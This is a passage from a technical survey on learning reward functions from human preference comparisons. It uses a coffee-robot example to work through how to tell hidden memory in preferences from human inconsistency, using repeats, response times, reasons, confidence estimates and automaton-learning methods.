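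Exact matching can look odd, since spotless feet after a muddy rug suggest that the rug was dry. It may be better to keep the robot's feet out of view in every clip. A person who still wants them wiped must be using the history, even if they care about the mud there now. Whether the robot needs a memory state then depends on its sensors, since a robot that can detect mud on its own feet needs only the label.

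### A change during the session

Suppose the learner asks 20 questions after c in the morning and 20 after r c in the afternoon. Whatever the history, the person cares mostly about speed in the morning and mostly about tidiness in the afternoon. They choose d 80% of the time in the morning and 20% in the afternoon, which looks exactly like a reversal caused by mud. If the learner had shuffled the questions, the person would have chosen d about 50% of the time after both histories.

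People's accuracy can change a lot within a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) identifies nine people in an image-labelling dataset who passed its attention checks but became less accurate by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. It also cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.70% in the late morning. Unlike a change in what the person wants, fatigue of this kind can't create a reversal, only hide one.

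Long runs of the same answer can be a sign of fatigue. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in the first batch to 1.7–1.9 in later ones, although the trend was weak for one of the three annotators. If trajectories are randomly assigned to the left and right sides in each comparison, an attentive person's left and right answers should form runs that average about two. A much longer average suggests that the person has stopped paying attention.

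Besides shuffling the questions, the learner can test for a trend by fitting

log-odds of choosing d = a + b·h + k·t,

where h is 1 after the rug and 0 otherwise, and t is the question's position in the session. An effect of history shows up in b and a steady drift in k. A sudden change calls for a comparison between blocks. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), one annotator labelled more items "annoying" as the work went on, but the rate was flat within each of two batches labelled on different days. The change was a jump between the batches, from 5.6% to 10.0% on one group of items. Because the items came in random order, drift would have affected all the groups being compared in much the same way.

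A trend test can't identify the cause of a trend if the study used a single fixed order. *Gaze-controlled segmentation improves object recognition accuracy in simulated phosphene vision* (2025) showed every participant the same images in the same sequence, so the researchers couldn't tell whether people had changed during the session or the later images were easier or harder.

#### Moods that a clip sets off

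A clip can also change the mood in which the person judges the next one. Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, model a person with several modes, such as cooperative and competitive driving, each with its own reward function. In the version with two modes, the probability of entering mode j after a clip is

exp Uⱼ(clip) / (exp U₁(clip) + exp U₂(clip)),

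where Uⱼ measures how well mode j would have suited what just happened. In their example, a white car cuts in and the person chooses to slow down. This is frustrating, so the next time they choose to block the other car. To a learner that asks separate comparisons, the change looks like noise. Basu and colleagues instead link the questions. They show one clip to set the mood, ask for a comparison that continues from it, and then ask for another that continues from the chosen trajectory.

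Their study of ten people did not confirm that moods matter. Each person's two learned reward functions were nearly the same, and ratings did not depend significantly on mode. The researchers suggest that legal driving leaves little room for differences and that the simulator may not have been realistic enough to make anyone angry.

Shuffling doesn't remove a mood that the history causes. A viewer annoyed by the rug crossing may want everything cleaner for a while. To detect this, the learner can follow a muddy clip with a question about a clean robot. A person who cares about mud on this robot's feet will choose d, while an annoyed one may still choose w d. The learner can also add the previous question's history to the regression as another term.

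### Answers from several people

*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) treats switching moods as a special case of a reward function with several modes. A group of people with different but stable preferences is just as hard to learn from. If half of them always choose d and half always choose w d, the pooled answers look like coin flips. Basu and colleagues cite a theoretical result that pairwise comparisons alone can recover only a reward function with a single mode. The learner therefore needs to record who gave each answer.

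Pooling answers from different people can also produce a false reversal, even when there are many answers, if they come from only a few people. Suppose two people always prefer speed and two always prefer wiping. The learner randomly assigns two of the four to each history and asks each person ten times. With probability one third, both people who prefer speed get the same history. Speed is then chosen 20 times out of 20 after one history and 0 times out of 20 after the other, which looks like overwhelming evidence of memory if a test treats all 40 answers as independent.

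Cycles in pooled answers can also look like hidden memory. Suppose three people rank three trajectories, from best to worst, as A B C, B C A and C A B. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority choices form a cycle even though nobody has made a mistake.

Pooling people's preferences is safer when everyone has the same goal. Knox and colleagues combined 1,812 preferences from 50 people after teaching them all the same rewards, expressed in dollars. When people judge by their own standards, they may not be answering the same question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. "Which robot did better?" is just as open to interpretation. People who interpret a question differently may each be perfectly consistent, so repeating it doesn't reveal the difference.

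The remedy is to have each person answer both halves of every swap. People with stable preferences switch only by mistake, so if mistakes are equally common after both histories, about as many people switch in one direction as in the other. Suppose that, of 30 people, 20 choose d after c and w d after r c, two do the opposite and eight don't switch. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 2 would occur about 0.01% of the time. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of judgements about paintings, also checked consistency within each person, by having every annotator repeat 30 pairs and by looking for cycles in each annotator's choices.

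### Judging what comes next

People who watch an unfinished trajectory often judge where it seems to be going. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, represent this by adding a term to the summed reward:

score = reward during the clip + V(final state),

where V is the reward the person expects afterwards, rightly or wrongly. In their example, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure quickly. A person who thinks that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right will prefer a move to the left. Someone who thinks the left side is a dead end may prefer the other clip, even though it costs twice as much so far.

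Knox and colleagues found this kind of influence in their human data. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to favour the clip that improved the vehicle's prospects more from start to end, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

A history can reverse a choice by changing what the person expects. Suppose someone wants a quick delivery without collisions, and the robot hits a box in the left corridor early in the clip. They now prefer the right corridor because their belief about the left one has changed, although their goal is the same. Similarly, someone may want the robot's muddy feet wiped only because it will later walk over a clean carpet. A penalty for dirtying the carpet, given when it happens, would express that preference without any memory. The robot would still need to know that its feet were dirty to plan ahead.

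If both continuations end in the same state and the person expects the same future after each, V cancels. For the coffee robot, the learner can specify that someone cleans the robot and switches it off after every delivery. If the preference for wiping then disappears, it came from what the person thought would happen next. Specifying what follows can also correct false beliefs, such as the belief that the box is still in the corridor.

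Marklund and Van Roy show in simulation that a learner can also estimate V along with the rewards. Their two simulated people had the same goal on a five-by-five grid, but only one believed that the robot could pass through walls. The learner recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the reward scale. Learning was faster when the clips ended in the same state. A human judge can't answer thousands of questions, so matching the endings is more practical.

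### Errors that depend on the clips

Some comparisons invite more mistakes than others. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe this by a function N(A, B), the probability that a teacher gives the wrong answer when comparing A with B. They tested several kinds of teacher:

- **Similarity noise:** the teacher errs on trajectories that are close together, either in the raw data or in a compressed version produced by a neural network.
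- **Magnitude noise:** the chance of an error depends on the difference in the size of some feature, such as the force applied at a robot's joints.
- **Uncertainty noise:** the teacher errs on the pairs for which the learner's current model predicts the most similar returns.
- **Hybrid noise:** the teacher errs where the model is uncertain and the trajectories are also similar or differ in magnitude.
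- **Adversarial noise:** the errors fall where the learner's error filter is least likely to catch them.
- **Language model noise:** an AI model that can interpret images gives the answers.

The main tests used RIME, a learner that treats an answer as suspicious if it disagrees strongly with the current model's prediction. On three simulated movement tasks, feature-dependent errors led to lower returns than random errors in 20 of 24 comparisons with 10% wrong answers, 11 with 20%, 18 with 30% and 16 with 40%. Hybrid noise was often the hardest to handle. Magnitude noise was sometimes easier than random errors, perhaps because RIME could learn to recognise the affected clips. In most cases, at least one of three learners with no explicit defence against errors did better than RIME.

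Errors on near ties sometimes do little harm. In a pole-balancing task, the smallest language model used as a teacher was wrong on 45.8% of pairs, mostly where the two images looked alike. The learner still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when errors were made at random on the same share of pairs. All the teachers were programs or AI models, so these experiments don't show how often people make such errors.

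In a history swap, errors can reverse the majority only if N exceeds one half. Under uncertainty noise, it does on the affected pairs, because the teacher always gets them wrong. A person could behave similarly if the camera angle made an immediate delivery look like a spill in every rug clip. They would choose w d after the rug without caring about mud. RIME's filter couldn't distinguish these errors from a real preference that the two-state machine can't represent, since both disagree with the machine's predictions.

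The learner can look for such errors by changing the camera angle, the length of the clip or the similarity of the continuations while keeping the events the same. It can also show the person a dry rug that looks like the muddy one and tell them it is dry. If they still want the feet wiped, mud is probably not the reason. A control choice unrelated to mud also helps, because a misleading camera angle should distort that choice too.

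### Framing and presentation order

Ghafouri and colleagues examined ratings of how harmful requests to a chatbot were. In 16.7% of the 281 cases where the same person had rated two equivalent requests with different wording, the scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 and 0 to two descriptions of the same dangerous interference with a nuclear reactor.

What the screen shows can change how people judge trajectories even when their goal stays the same. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught everyone the same rewards for a delivery task. In one experiment with 124 people, some saw each clip's summed reward, some saw its regret, and the rest saw neither. Both displays moved choices towards the quantity shown, although the instructions didn't tell anyone to use it. Training people to judge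 by one of the two quantities also moved their choices towards it, but when the training and the comparisons used different tasks, only the training on summed reward carried over. Changing only the question had weaker effects, which were significant only for some ways of judging and in some settings.

A swap is therefore unreliable if the wording or display differs between its halves, for example if a caption mentions dirty feet only after the rug. The layout can cause the same problem. Suppose a person picks the right-hand clip 80% of the time, whatever it shows. If d is on the right after c and on the left after r c, they will choose d 80% of the time after c and 20% after r c. Showing d equally often on each side after each history brings both rates to 50%. If the clips play one after the other, the learner should balance their order in the same way.

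The history can also frame the person's choice, because seeing a muddy rug may make them think about cleanliness. To test for this, the learner can show the robot walking past the rug without stepping on it. If the person then wants the robot's clean feet wiped, they are reacting to the sight of the rug.

### Which causes the checks can separate

| Cause | Signature in the data | Control |
|---|---|---|
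| Coarse labels | Choices follow the visible scene, even after identical label strings | Use the same final scene after both histories |
| Change during the session | Choices shift over time after both histories | Shuffle the questions; test for trends and jumps |
| Mood set off by a clip | The effect carries over to the next question | Vary the preceding question |
| Several people pooled | Few individuals switch, and about equally in both directions | Have each person answer both halves |
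| Expectations or false beliefs | The effect shrinks when the same future follows both clips | Match the end states; say what follows |
| Errors that depend on the clips | Unrelated choices with the same visual feature also go wrong | Vary the camera, length and similarity; use a dry rug |
| Framing and order | Choices follow the wording, the side or the mere sight of the rug | Keep the wording fixed; balance sides and order; bypass the rug |

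Good design can largely remove drift, pooling and side bias. Coarse labels are also manageable if the learner can control what the final scene shows.

Three causes can still be indistinguishable from memory after every check. The person may consistently misread what happens after a muddy crossing, whatever the camera angle. They may believe something about the robot's future and keep believing it when told otherwise. Or the crossing may put them in a mood that fades before the next question. All three start with the same event as a real concern about mud and can lead to the same choices.

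The mood even meets the definition of hidden memory, since the person's preference does depend on the history while the mood lasts. A machine with a state for the rug would predict that person's answers correctly. But a robot that acted on that state would wipe its feet because of a temporary irritation, and the person may not want that once they have calmed down.

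## Asking for reasons, strength of preference and other side information

Someone who minds mud and someone who misreads every clip with a rug in it can make identical choices. But if the learner asks why they wanted the robot to wipe its feet, the first may mention the mud and the second may say that the other robot spilled the coffee. A reason is one kind of side information, which is anything the learner collects beyond the choice itself. Other kinds include strength ratings, response times, demonstrations and corrections. Each can help explain a contradiction, but each requires a further assumption about the person.

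### Strength and confidence

The simplest question to add is whether the chosen option is "slightly better" or "much better", which takes a second click after each choice. The learner has to assume that people make fewer mistakes when they report a strong preference. The chatbot retests in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* support this, with estimated error rates of about 0.15 for strong preferences and 0.29 for slight ones, although the sample was small.

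Suppose repeats have established that the person prefers c d to c w d, and the learner assigns a 10% probability to mud reversing this preference. The person now picks r c w d over r c d. By Bayes' rule, this answer multiplies the odds of memory, initially 1/9, by the likelihood ratio (1 − e)/e.

| The person's mark | Error rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance of memory after one answer | After three such answers |
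|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 0.15 | 5.7 | 39% | 95% |
| Slightly better | 0.29 | 2.4 | 21% | 62% |

Three strong contradictions are therefore nearly enough to determine whether the cause is human inconsistency or hidden memory, while three slight ones leave both explanations plausible. The last column assumes that the errors are fresh. Strength of preference doesn't help identify persistent errors, because a person who misreads a clip can be completely confident in their judgment.

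The table also assumes that the person uses each mark equally often whether or not mud matters. In the four-state machine, wiping muddy feet is worth 5, so a person with those preferences should usually mark it as much better. Suppose the person uses that mark 80% of the time if mud matters and 20% if it doesn't. The ratio for a strong answer then rises to about 23. The ratio for a slight one falls to 0.6, so a slight preference for wiping would be weak evidence against a strong dislike of mud.

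Strength ratings can reveal memory even when the choice stays the same. With the four-state returns, delivering the coffee beats stopping by 10 when the feet are clean and by 4 when they are muddy, so the person chooses delivery almost every time after either history. But they may rate delivery as much better in the first case and slightly better in the second. Discounting or a confusing clip could also weaken the rating, so the learner still needs a control choice unrelated to mud.

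People may mean different things by "much better" and "slightly better". *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares strength only within groups of similar answers, such as those from one annotator. It ranks each group's comparisons from strongest to weakest and fits scores whose differences follow the same order. On a collection of text comparisons, using ratings of "slight" or "clear" raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by only 0.6 percentage points over the Bradley–Terry rule, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Measuring strength by agreement among four annotators raised it by 3.0 points, but this is of little use for learning one person's preferences.

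### Response times

People usually answer faster when one option is clearly better. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) use this pattern to recover preferences from noisy choices.

They begin with a problem that can't be solved using choice frequencies. In the paper's example, a person whose attitude to risk varies from moment to moment chooses between 1 for certain and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. The person chooses the certain payment 60% of the time, yet the lottery has the higher average utility for them, because their preference can be much stronger when they favor the lottery. Without any assumption about the noise, we therefore can't infer the average preference from the majority choice.

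Response times help because large differences produce fast answers. Let p be the probability of choosing A over B, and let F_A(t) and F_B(t) be the shares of A answers and B answers that arrive by time t. The theorem states that the person prefers A on average, or is indifferent, if

F_B(t) ≤ p/(1 − p) × F_A(t) for every t.

In other words, for any cut-off time, the person chooses A within that time at least as often as B. Faster answers come from larger differences, so for any given size, differences at least that large must favour A at least as often as B. The average difference therefore can't favour B.

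Suppose that after the history r c, the person chooses w d 12 times and d 8 times. If three of the w d answers and five of the d answers came within two seconds, the condition fails, and the majority for wiping might be misleading. However, the theorem is about true frequencies, and 20 answers are too few to check them at every cut-off. If the condition holds for d after c and for w d after r c, with strict inequality at some cut-off in each case, the average preference reverses between the two histories, even if the noise is lopsided.

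The same test may help with cycles. At most two of the three choices in a cycle can satisfy the strict condition, so response times can sometimes show which choice is misleading. But the theorem assumes that people always choose what they value more at that moment. Someone who mistakenly sees a spill in a clip may reject it quickly every time, so response times can't distinguish a persistent error from memory.

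#### From times to strengths

Most recent work in preference learning makes a stronger assumption, the drift-diffusion model. In this model, evidence for one option or the other builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold. Choices then follow the Bradley–Terry rule. If we code the two choices as +1 and −1 and set the threshold to 1, then

difference in value = average choice / average decision time.

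For the coffee robot, the model gives these predictions, with β = 1 and the time for an exact tie set to 1:

| Choice | Difference in return | Chosen | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| c d over c w d | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| r c w d over r c d | 5 | 99.3% | 0.39 |
| Deliver over stop, clean feet | 10 | 99.995% | 0.20 |
| Deliver over stop, muddy feet | 4 | 98.2% | 0.48 |

In the last two rows, the choices hardly differ, but the decision takes 2.4 times as long when the feet are muddy. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) likewise finds that response times add the most information when preferences are strong and little when they are weak. The researchers fitted the model to people in three existing data sets and used the fitted model to simulate further answers. Learners that used both choices and response times found the best option more reliably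 than those that used choices alone.

When an answer contradicts a person's other answers, a slow response suggests that the options are nearly tied, which makes a slip more likely. It doesn't show that this answer is a slip, because in the basic drift-diffusion model right and wrong answers to the same comparison take equally long on average.

Two later papers extend the theory. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) designed their method so that small mistakes in modelling the times have little effect on the learned rewards. They prove that adding response times to choices reduces the growth of the estimation error with the size of the rewards from exponential to polynomial. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies models that adapt to a new kind of person from a few examples. It shows that choices alone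 aren't enough for this to work for every possible reward, but that choices and response times together are enough if several people share the same reward and follow the drift-diffusion model.

Kaufmann and colleagues, however, found that real response times were not a useful measure of preference strength in the text comparisons they studied, and suggest that the annotators' other tasks, such as writing justifications, may have obscured the relationship. A learner should therefore record the time of the choice before asking anything else. With video, it should start the clock when the two clips first differ, because the person has nothing to decide while watching the shared history.

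### Asking for a reason

Comparisons can show that some part of the history matters, but the learner may need many of them to find out which part. A person can say the reason directly, such as "its feet were muddy". *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) mentions earlier work that asks people which features make a trajectory preferable. A useful version for hidden memory asks the person to mark the moment in the video that decided their answer. Both clips in a history swap begin with the same history, so a mark on the rug crossing suggests that the history influenced the choice.

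People often don't know why they made a choice, although asking for their reasons assumes that they do. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked for their reasons. People missed most of the switches and explained choices they hadn't made. Someone who clicked the wrong clip by accident might similarly look at it again and find a reason to like it.

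The wording of the question affects how strong a reason is as evidence. Suppose a person answering an open question mentions mud 60% of the time when it decided their choice and 10% of the time when the choice was a slip. Mentioning mud then favours memory over a slip by 6 to 1. A checklist that includes "muddy feet" might raise these rates to 80% and 40%, reducing the ratio to 2 to 1. Asking for a reason after a catch item with identical clips can show how readily the person invents one.

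A reason is most useful as a hypothesis to test. If the person mentions mud, the learner can predict which way the preference will reverse, then run a new history swap with a clean and a muddy robot. If the person mentions a spill that never happened, the learner has found a persistent error that repeating the query would never have exposed, and it can show the person the event from another angle.

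### Showing the person the contradiction

The learner can also show both answers together with the question "Would you keep both of these, or change one?" This tests fairly directly whether the conflict is a slip or a real preference, but people may feel pressure to appear consistent. Some will defend a slip with an invented reason, and others will withdraw a real preference because the two situations look the same at first glance.

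Suppose the person keeps both answers 90% of the time if mud matters and 30% of the time if one answer was a slip. Keeping both then favours memory by 3 to 1, and changing one favours a slip by 7 to 1. A fresh repeat of the muddy comparison favours one side or the other by 9 to 1 if e is 0.1. A repeat is therefore better evidence against fresh errors, and it puts less pressure on the person. The advantage of confrontation is that someone who watches the clips again may notice that they misread one.

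The learner can estimate these rates from cases with known answers. For real preferences, it can use the swap about fetching coffee, which should certainly reverse. For slips, it can use identical comparisons that the person answered both ways. The estimate for slips may be too low, because the inconsistency is easier to see when the clips are identical.

Neutral wording helps when asking someone about conflicting answers, because "you contradicted yourself" is likely to make people defensive. The learner should ask only after it has finished the repeats and swaps, because once someone has defended or withdrawn an answer, their later answers to related comparisons are no longer independent.

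### When no hypothesis explains the person

A person can demonstrate a task by guiding the robot through it, or correct the robot by pushing it while it is moving. For example, someone who guides the robot to wipe its feet after r c but not after c gives evidence of memory that doesn't depend on reading two clips correctly. However, the learner has to assume that people can physically carry out what they prefer.

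Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed a way for a robot to estimate whether any of its hypotheses explains such input. Each hypothesis is a list of weights θ on features the robot knows about, such as the distance from a laptop. If Φ(ξ) lists the features of trajectory ξ, its cost is θ·Φ(ξ), and the probability that the person demonstrates it is

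P(ξ | θ, β) = exp(−β θ·Φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(−β θ·Φ(ξ′)),

where the sum runs over the possible trajectories ξ′. The constant β plays the same role as in the Bradley–Terry rule. Many learners fix β in advance. Here the robot instead learns θ and β together, multiplying its current belief in each pair by P(ξ | θ, β) after every demonstration and rescaling the results to add up to one. It keeps the length of θ fixed, because doubling θ and halving β would give the same probabilities.

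If some θ explains the input well, the belief concentrates on that θ with a high β. If none does, the most likely β is low for every θ, and the robot can ask for clarification or ignore the input. Bobu and colleagues call β the robot's situational confidence.

They tested only demonstrations and corrections, but suggest the idea could extend to other kinds of input. When the wiping questions are split evenly between clean and muddy histories, the two-state coffee machine fits only half of the answers from a careful person who minds mud. The best-fitting β is therefore 0 if x can't be zero.

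#### The robot-arm experiments

In the first experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model included three features: movement efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It used 19 possible sets of weights and nine possible values of β between 0.01 and 100.

| What people demonstrated | Did the robot know the feature? | Result |
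|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | High confidence in the right weights for 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep away from the person's body | No | Low confidence in all weights |
| Keep away from the body, from a different starting point | No | High confidence in the laptop feature for some demonstrations |
| Keep close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, correct from all 12 |

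In the third case, some people's movements happened to avoid the laptop as well as their body, so the robot inferred a plausible but wrong explanation. Demonstrations that passed close to the laptop revealed the mistake. A reward machine could be wrong in the same way if every muddy clip were also long and the machine already tracked time. The table task was difficult instead because most people lowered the cup gradually, while the ideal movement went straight down and then along the table.

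For corrections, the robot estimates β from how efficiently the person pushes, comparing the push with the smallest one that would have changed the features in its model by the same amount. If someone pushes mostly sideways and the model includes only height, most of the effort looks wasted, so β is low. In a test with another 12 people, β was significantly higher when the model included the feature they were correcting.

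A further study with 12 participants compared a robot that used this estimate with one that always treated corrections as reliable. When people corrected a feature missing from the robot's model, such as the angle of the cup, the first robot came significantly closer to the desired behaviour. When the feature was in the model, there was no significant difference. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the first robot. That robot still didn't learn the missing feature, but it avoided learning the wrong things about the features in its model.

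#### Careless person or missing feature?

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that when confidence is low, the method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave. In the laptop task, the most likely β was about 100 for a single good demonstration but about 1 for all 12 together. Two demonstrations that came too close to the laptop were enough to cause this drop, although the robot knew the right feature.

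High confidence can also be misleading. When the robot has many hypotheses, one of them may fit almost any small set of inputs, just as a tree-shaped reward machine fits any set of answers that has no repeats or cycles. Bobu and colleagues conclude that in this case the robot needs more inputs and more varied ones.

Repeated comparisons can help with the first problem, because a person who dislikes mud repeats their earlier answers far more often than a person who answers at random. Low confidence combined with high agreement between repeated answers therefore suggests that the machine is missing something, unless the person keeps making the same errors.

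### Using a diagnosis to choose comparisons

Merker and colleagues diagnose a person's earlier teaching to decide what to ask next. Their robot first learns from demonstrations. An existing method then sorts the features into those the person taught well, those they neglected and those irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, assumes nothing about the weights of the neglected ones and sets the weights of the irrelevant ones close to zero. It then picks the comparisons that should teach it the most, mainly pairs that differ in the neglected features. It can also tell the person which features to focus on.

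In simulation, the robot with this starting belief earned 13.0% more reward than a standard learner after five comparisons and 11.3% more after ten. In a study with 12 people, the starting belief and the explanations each improved learning significantly, and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. The researchers gave the robot a correct diagnosis in this study, so they didn't test the effect of a wrong one.

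To apply this to hidden memory, the learner could list events its machine might need to remember, such as rug crossings, and start without assumptions about their effects. The same selection rule would then favour swaps that differ in those events. The explanations are riskier. Someone who hears "please focus on the muddy feet" may choose wiping only because of the instruction. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others. A learner still trying to find out whether mud matters should therefore choose its questions this way but leave out the explanation.

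### Cost and directness

The table lists the kinds of side information from cheapest to most expensive. The directness ranking (1 is the most direct) is a judgement based on the arguments and evidence above.

| Side information | Cost to the person | Directness | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | None | 5 | Suggests how close the options are |
| Strength or confidence | One click | 4 | Changes the weight of a contradiction |
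| Reason | A sentence, or a mark on the video | 2 | Names the event, or reveals a misreading |
| Showing the contradiction | Watching two pairs of clips again | 1 | Asks whether both answers were intended |
| Demonstration or correction | Physical effort, with a robot present | 3 | Tests the preference without a comparison |

Merker and colleagues measured how much effort demonstrations take. People who answered comparisons rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, while a separate group who guided a robot arm rated it at 31.7. The difference in overall workload, 17.4 against 24.2, could have been due to chance.

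Strength ratings take little enough effort to collect with every comparison, and recording response times takes no extra effort from the person. Asking for reasons and confronting people with their contradictions are more useful for the few contradictions that remain after repeated comparisons, which may still come from persistent errors. Demonstrations are worth the effort mainly when the person seems to have trouble judging the clips.

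## What automaton-learning algorithms do with contradictory answers

Without side information, most existing algorithms handle conflicting answers by a fixed rule: they take a vote, add a state, keep the newer answer or discard the less likely one. Such a rule makes the learner favour either human error or hidden memory as the explanation before the person has answered any questions.

### Voting on every comparison

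The simplest rule is to ask for each comparison several times and keep the majority answer. REMAP needs something like this because it has no way to treat an answer as a mistake.

The number of answers REMAP needs depends on how many trajectories it has to sort. The table for a machine with four states, three outputs and four labels can hold up to 560 trajectories, by the count in Hsiung and colleagues' proof, if no counterexample is longer than four labels. If the table holds only 100, ranking them takes at least 99 comparisons, because the compared pairs have to link all the trajectories together. For all 99 majorities to be right with 95% probability, each can have at most about a 0.05% chance of being wrong.

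| Error rate e | Answers per comparison | Answers in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 11 | 1,089 |
| 0.20 | 25 | 2,475 |
| 0.29 | 55 | 5,445 |

Participants in the *FARPLS* study took about 12 seconds per comparison, so the middle row would take one person eight hours. REMAP also needs more than the minimum of 99 comparisons. It sorts by randomized quicksort, which compares every trajectory with one picked at random and then sorts the better and worse groups in the same way. If the trajectories fall into three equally common grades, this takes about 186 comparisons on average, which brings the total to about 5,000 answers at an error rate of 0.20.

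The learner can save more than half of these answers by repeating each comparison only until one answer leads the other by six. At an error rate of 0.20, the leading answer is then wrong in about one of every 4,100 comparisons, and a comparison takes ten answers on average. The quicksort total falls to about 1,900 answers.

All these figures assume that errors occur independently each time a question is repeated. Voting can't remove an error that recurs on every repeat, so REMAP adds extra states to explain it. Voting therefore treats whatever changes between repeats as error and whatever stays the same as memory.

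A wrong majority answer is also hard to notice afterwards. Quicksort skips any comparison whose result follows from earlier answers, so the answers don't form cycles. A mistaken "equal" is especially damaging because REMAP merges everything it has found equal to either trajectory. Removing the "equal" button doesn't help, because majority voting will then rank trajectories the person values equally, and that ranking can split one state into two.

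### Keeping the answers outside the learner

Voting has to settle each contradiction before it reaches the learner. *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (Ferreira, Henry and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that lets some contradictions through and corrects the resulting errors later. It learns models of machines, such as network protocols, that return an output for every input symbol.

An ordinary automaton learner stores what it has observed inside the structure it uses to build its hypothesis. If one observation turns out to be wrong, it has to rebuild that structure and repeat many tests. Ferreira and colleagues move the observations into a separate observation tree, which a component called the reviser manages:

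1. The learner sends each question to the reviser, which answers from the tree if it can and otherwise tests the machine.
2. The reviser adds every new result to the tree. If the result conflicts with an older one, it decides which to keep.
3. After a conflict that changes an earlier answer, the reviser prunes the learner, in the simplest version by restarting it.
4. The learner rebuilds its hypothesis from the answers still in the tree, which costs no new tests.

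The reviser can resolve a conflict in two ways. The "most recent" rule keeps the newest result, which makes sense if the machine may have changed. The "most frequent" rule keeps the most common result, which makes sense if the conflict comes from random noise. For a person with a fresh error rate of 0.20, the newest answer is wrong 20% of the time no matter how long the session lasts, while the most frequent answer becomes more reliable as the question is repeated. The newest answer is better only if the person has changed their mind.

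The experiments covered 36 models of real systems, with 4 to 66 states and 7 to 22 input symbols. Noise replaced symbols at random in either the inputs or the outputs, with probability 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 per symbol. These rates aren't comparable with e, because a test of ten symbols at the highest rate has a 65% chance of at least one replacement. The new framework learned the right model in 95.5% of runs, against 79.5% for standard learners that used voting. Both did almost perfectly at the lowest noise level, so the difference came from the higher two. Much of the gain came from needing fewer repeats.

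The standard learners' voting rule can easily let an error through if it repeats a question too few times. In the setting with the fewest repeats, it asked each question five times, stopped if at least 80% of the answers agreed, and otherwise continued up to ten. If a person errs 20% of the time, the first check alone would accept a wrong answer in 0.7% of comparisons. Over 99 comparisons, that gives a nearly even chance of at least one mistake.

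#### What counts as a conflict

Ferreira and colleagues define a conflict as a contradiction that no model of the chosen kind can express, such as the same input giving two different outputs. The two coffee answers are not a conflict, because a machine with a state for mud fits both. The framework therefore attributes contradictions across different histories to memory, and treats a contradiction as error only when no amount of memory can explain it.

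This default is less risky than it sounds because the framework can undo its effects. Suppose the learner adds a state for mud after one answer, and then three repeats of the same question all get the opposite answer. Under the most-frequent rule, the reviser changes the stored answer, and the learner rebuilds the two-state machine without asking the person any more questions.

For comparisons, the tree would have to become a graph with an arrow from the losing trajectory to the winning one. Repeating a comparison would add votes, and a cycle would count as a conflict even if no comparison had received two different answers. A reasonable rule would then remove the arrow in the cycle with the smallest lead in votes.

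The graph would find fewer errors than the tree does, though. A machine returns an output at every step of a test, so a test that extends an earlier one also rechecks the earlier outputs, which reveals mistakes without deliberate repetition. A comparison between r c w d and r c d doesn't recheck any earlier comparison, so with a human judge the learner would have to schedule repeats and some redundant comparisons to get the same benefit.

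Ferreira and colleagues also have the learner choose as its final model the hypothesis that appeared most often during the session, rather than the last one, because noise tends to produce odd machines that soon disappear. A learner could apply the same idea to a single state, such as the mud state, by recording how often it remains in the hypothesis as new answers arrive. In their experiments, they combined this way of choosing the final model with the most-recent rule for conflicts, and they left the most-frequent rule under heavy noise for later work.

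### Random errors and structured deviations

Repeats and revisions don't help with persistent errors. The most informative experiments on these errors are those by Ye and colleagues, described earlier, in which an optimized version of Angluin's algorithm queried a device whose errors were either random or followed a rule.

To measure success, Ye and colleagues define the information gain as

gain = (share of strings on which the device is wrong) / (share on which the learned automaton is wrong),

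where "wrong" means different from the original automaton. A gain above 1 means that learning removed noise, and a gain below 1 means that it added some.

The rule-based deviations came from a counter. It starts at a number between zero and the size of the alphabet, and each label adds a fixed amount between −1 and 6. The resulting device accepts everything the original automaton accepts, plus any string whose total ends at zero or below. A person who judged this way would approve of any trajectory with enough wiping to offset the rug crossings, whatever else the robot did.

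| Deviation | Strings the device gets wrong | Strings the learned automaton gets wrong | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1% | 12.6% | 0.07 |
| Random | 0.25% | 0.33% | 0.75 |
| Random | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5.5 |
| Random | 0.1% | 0.006% | 15.8 |
| Counter | 1.2% | 2.6% | 0.48 |
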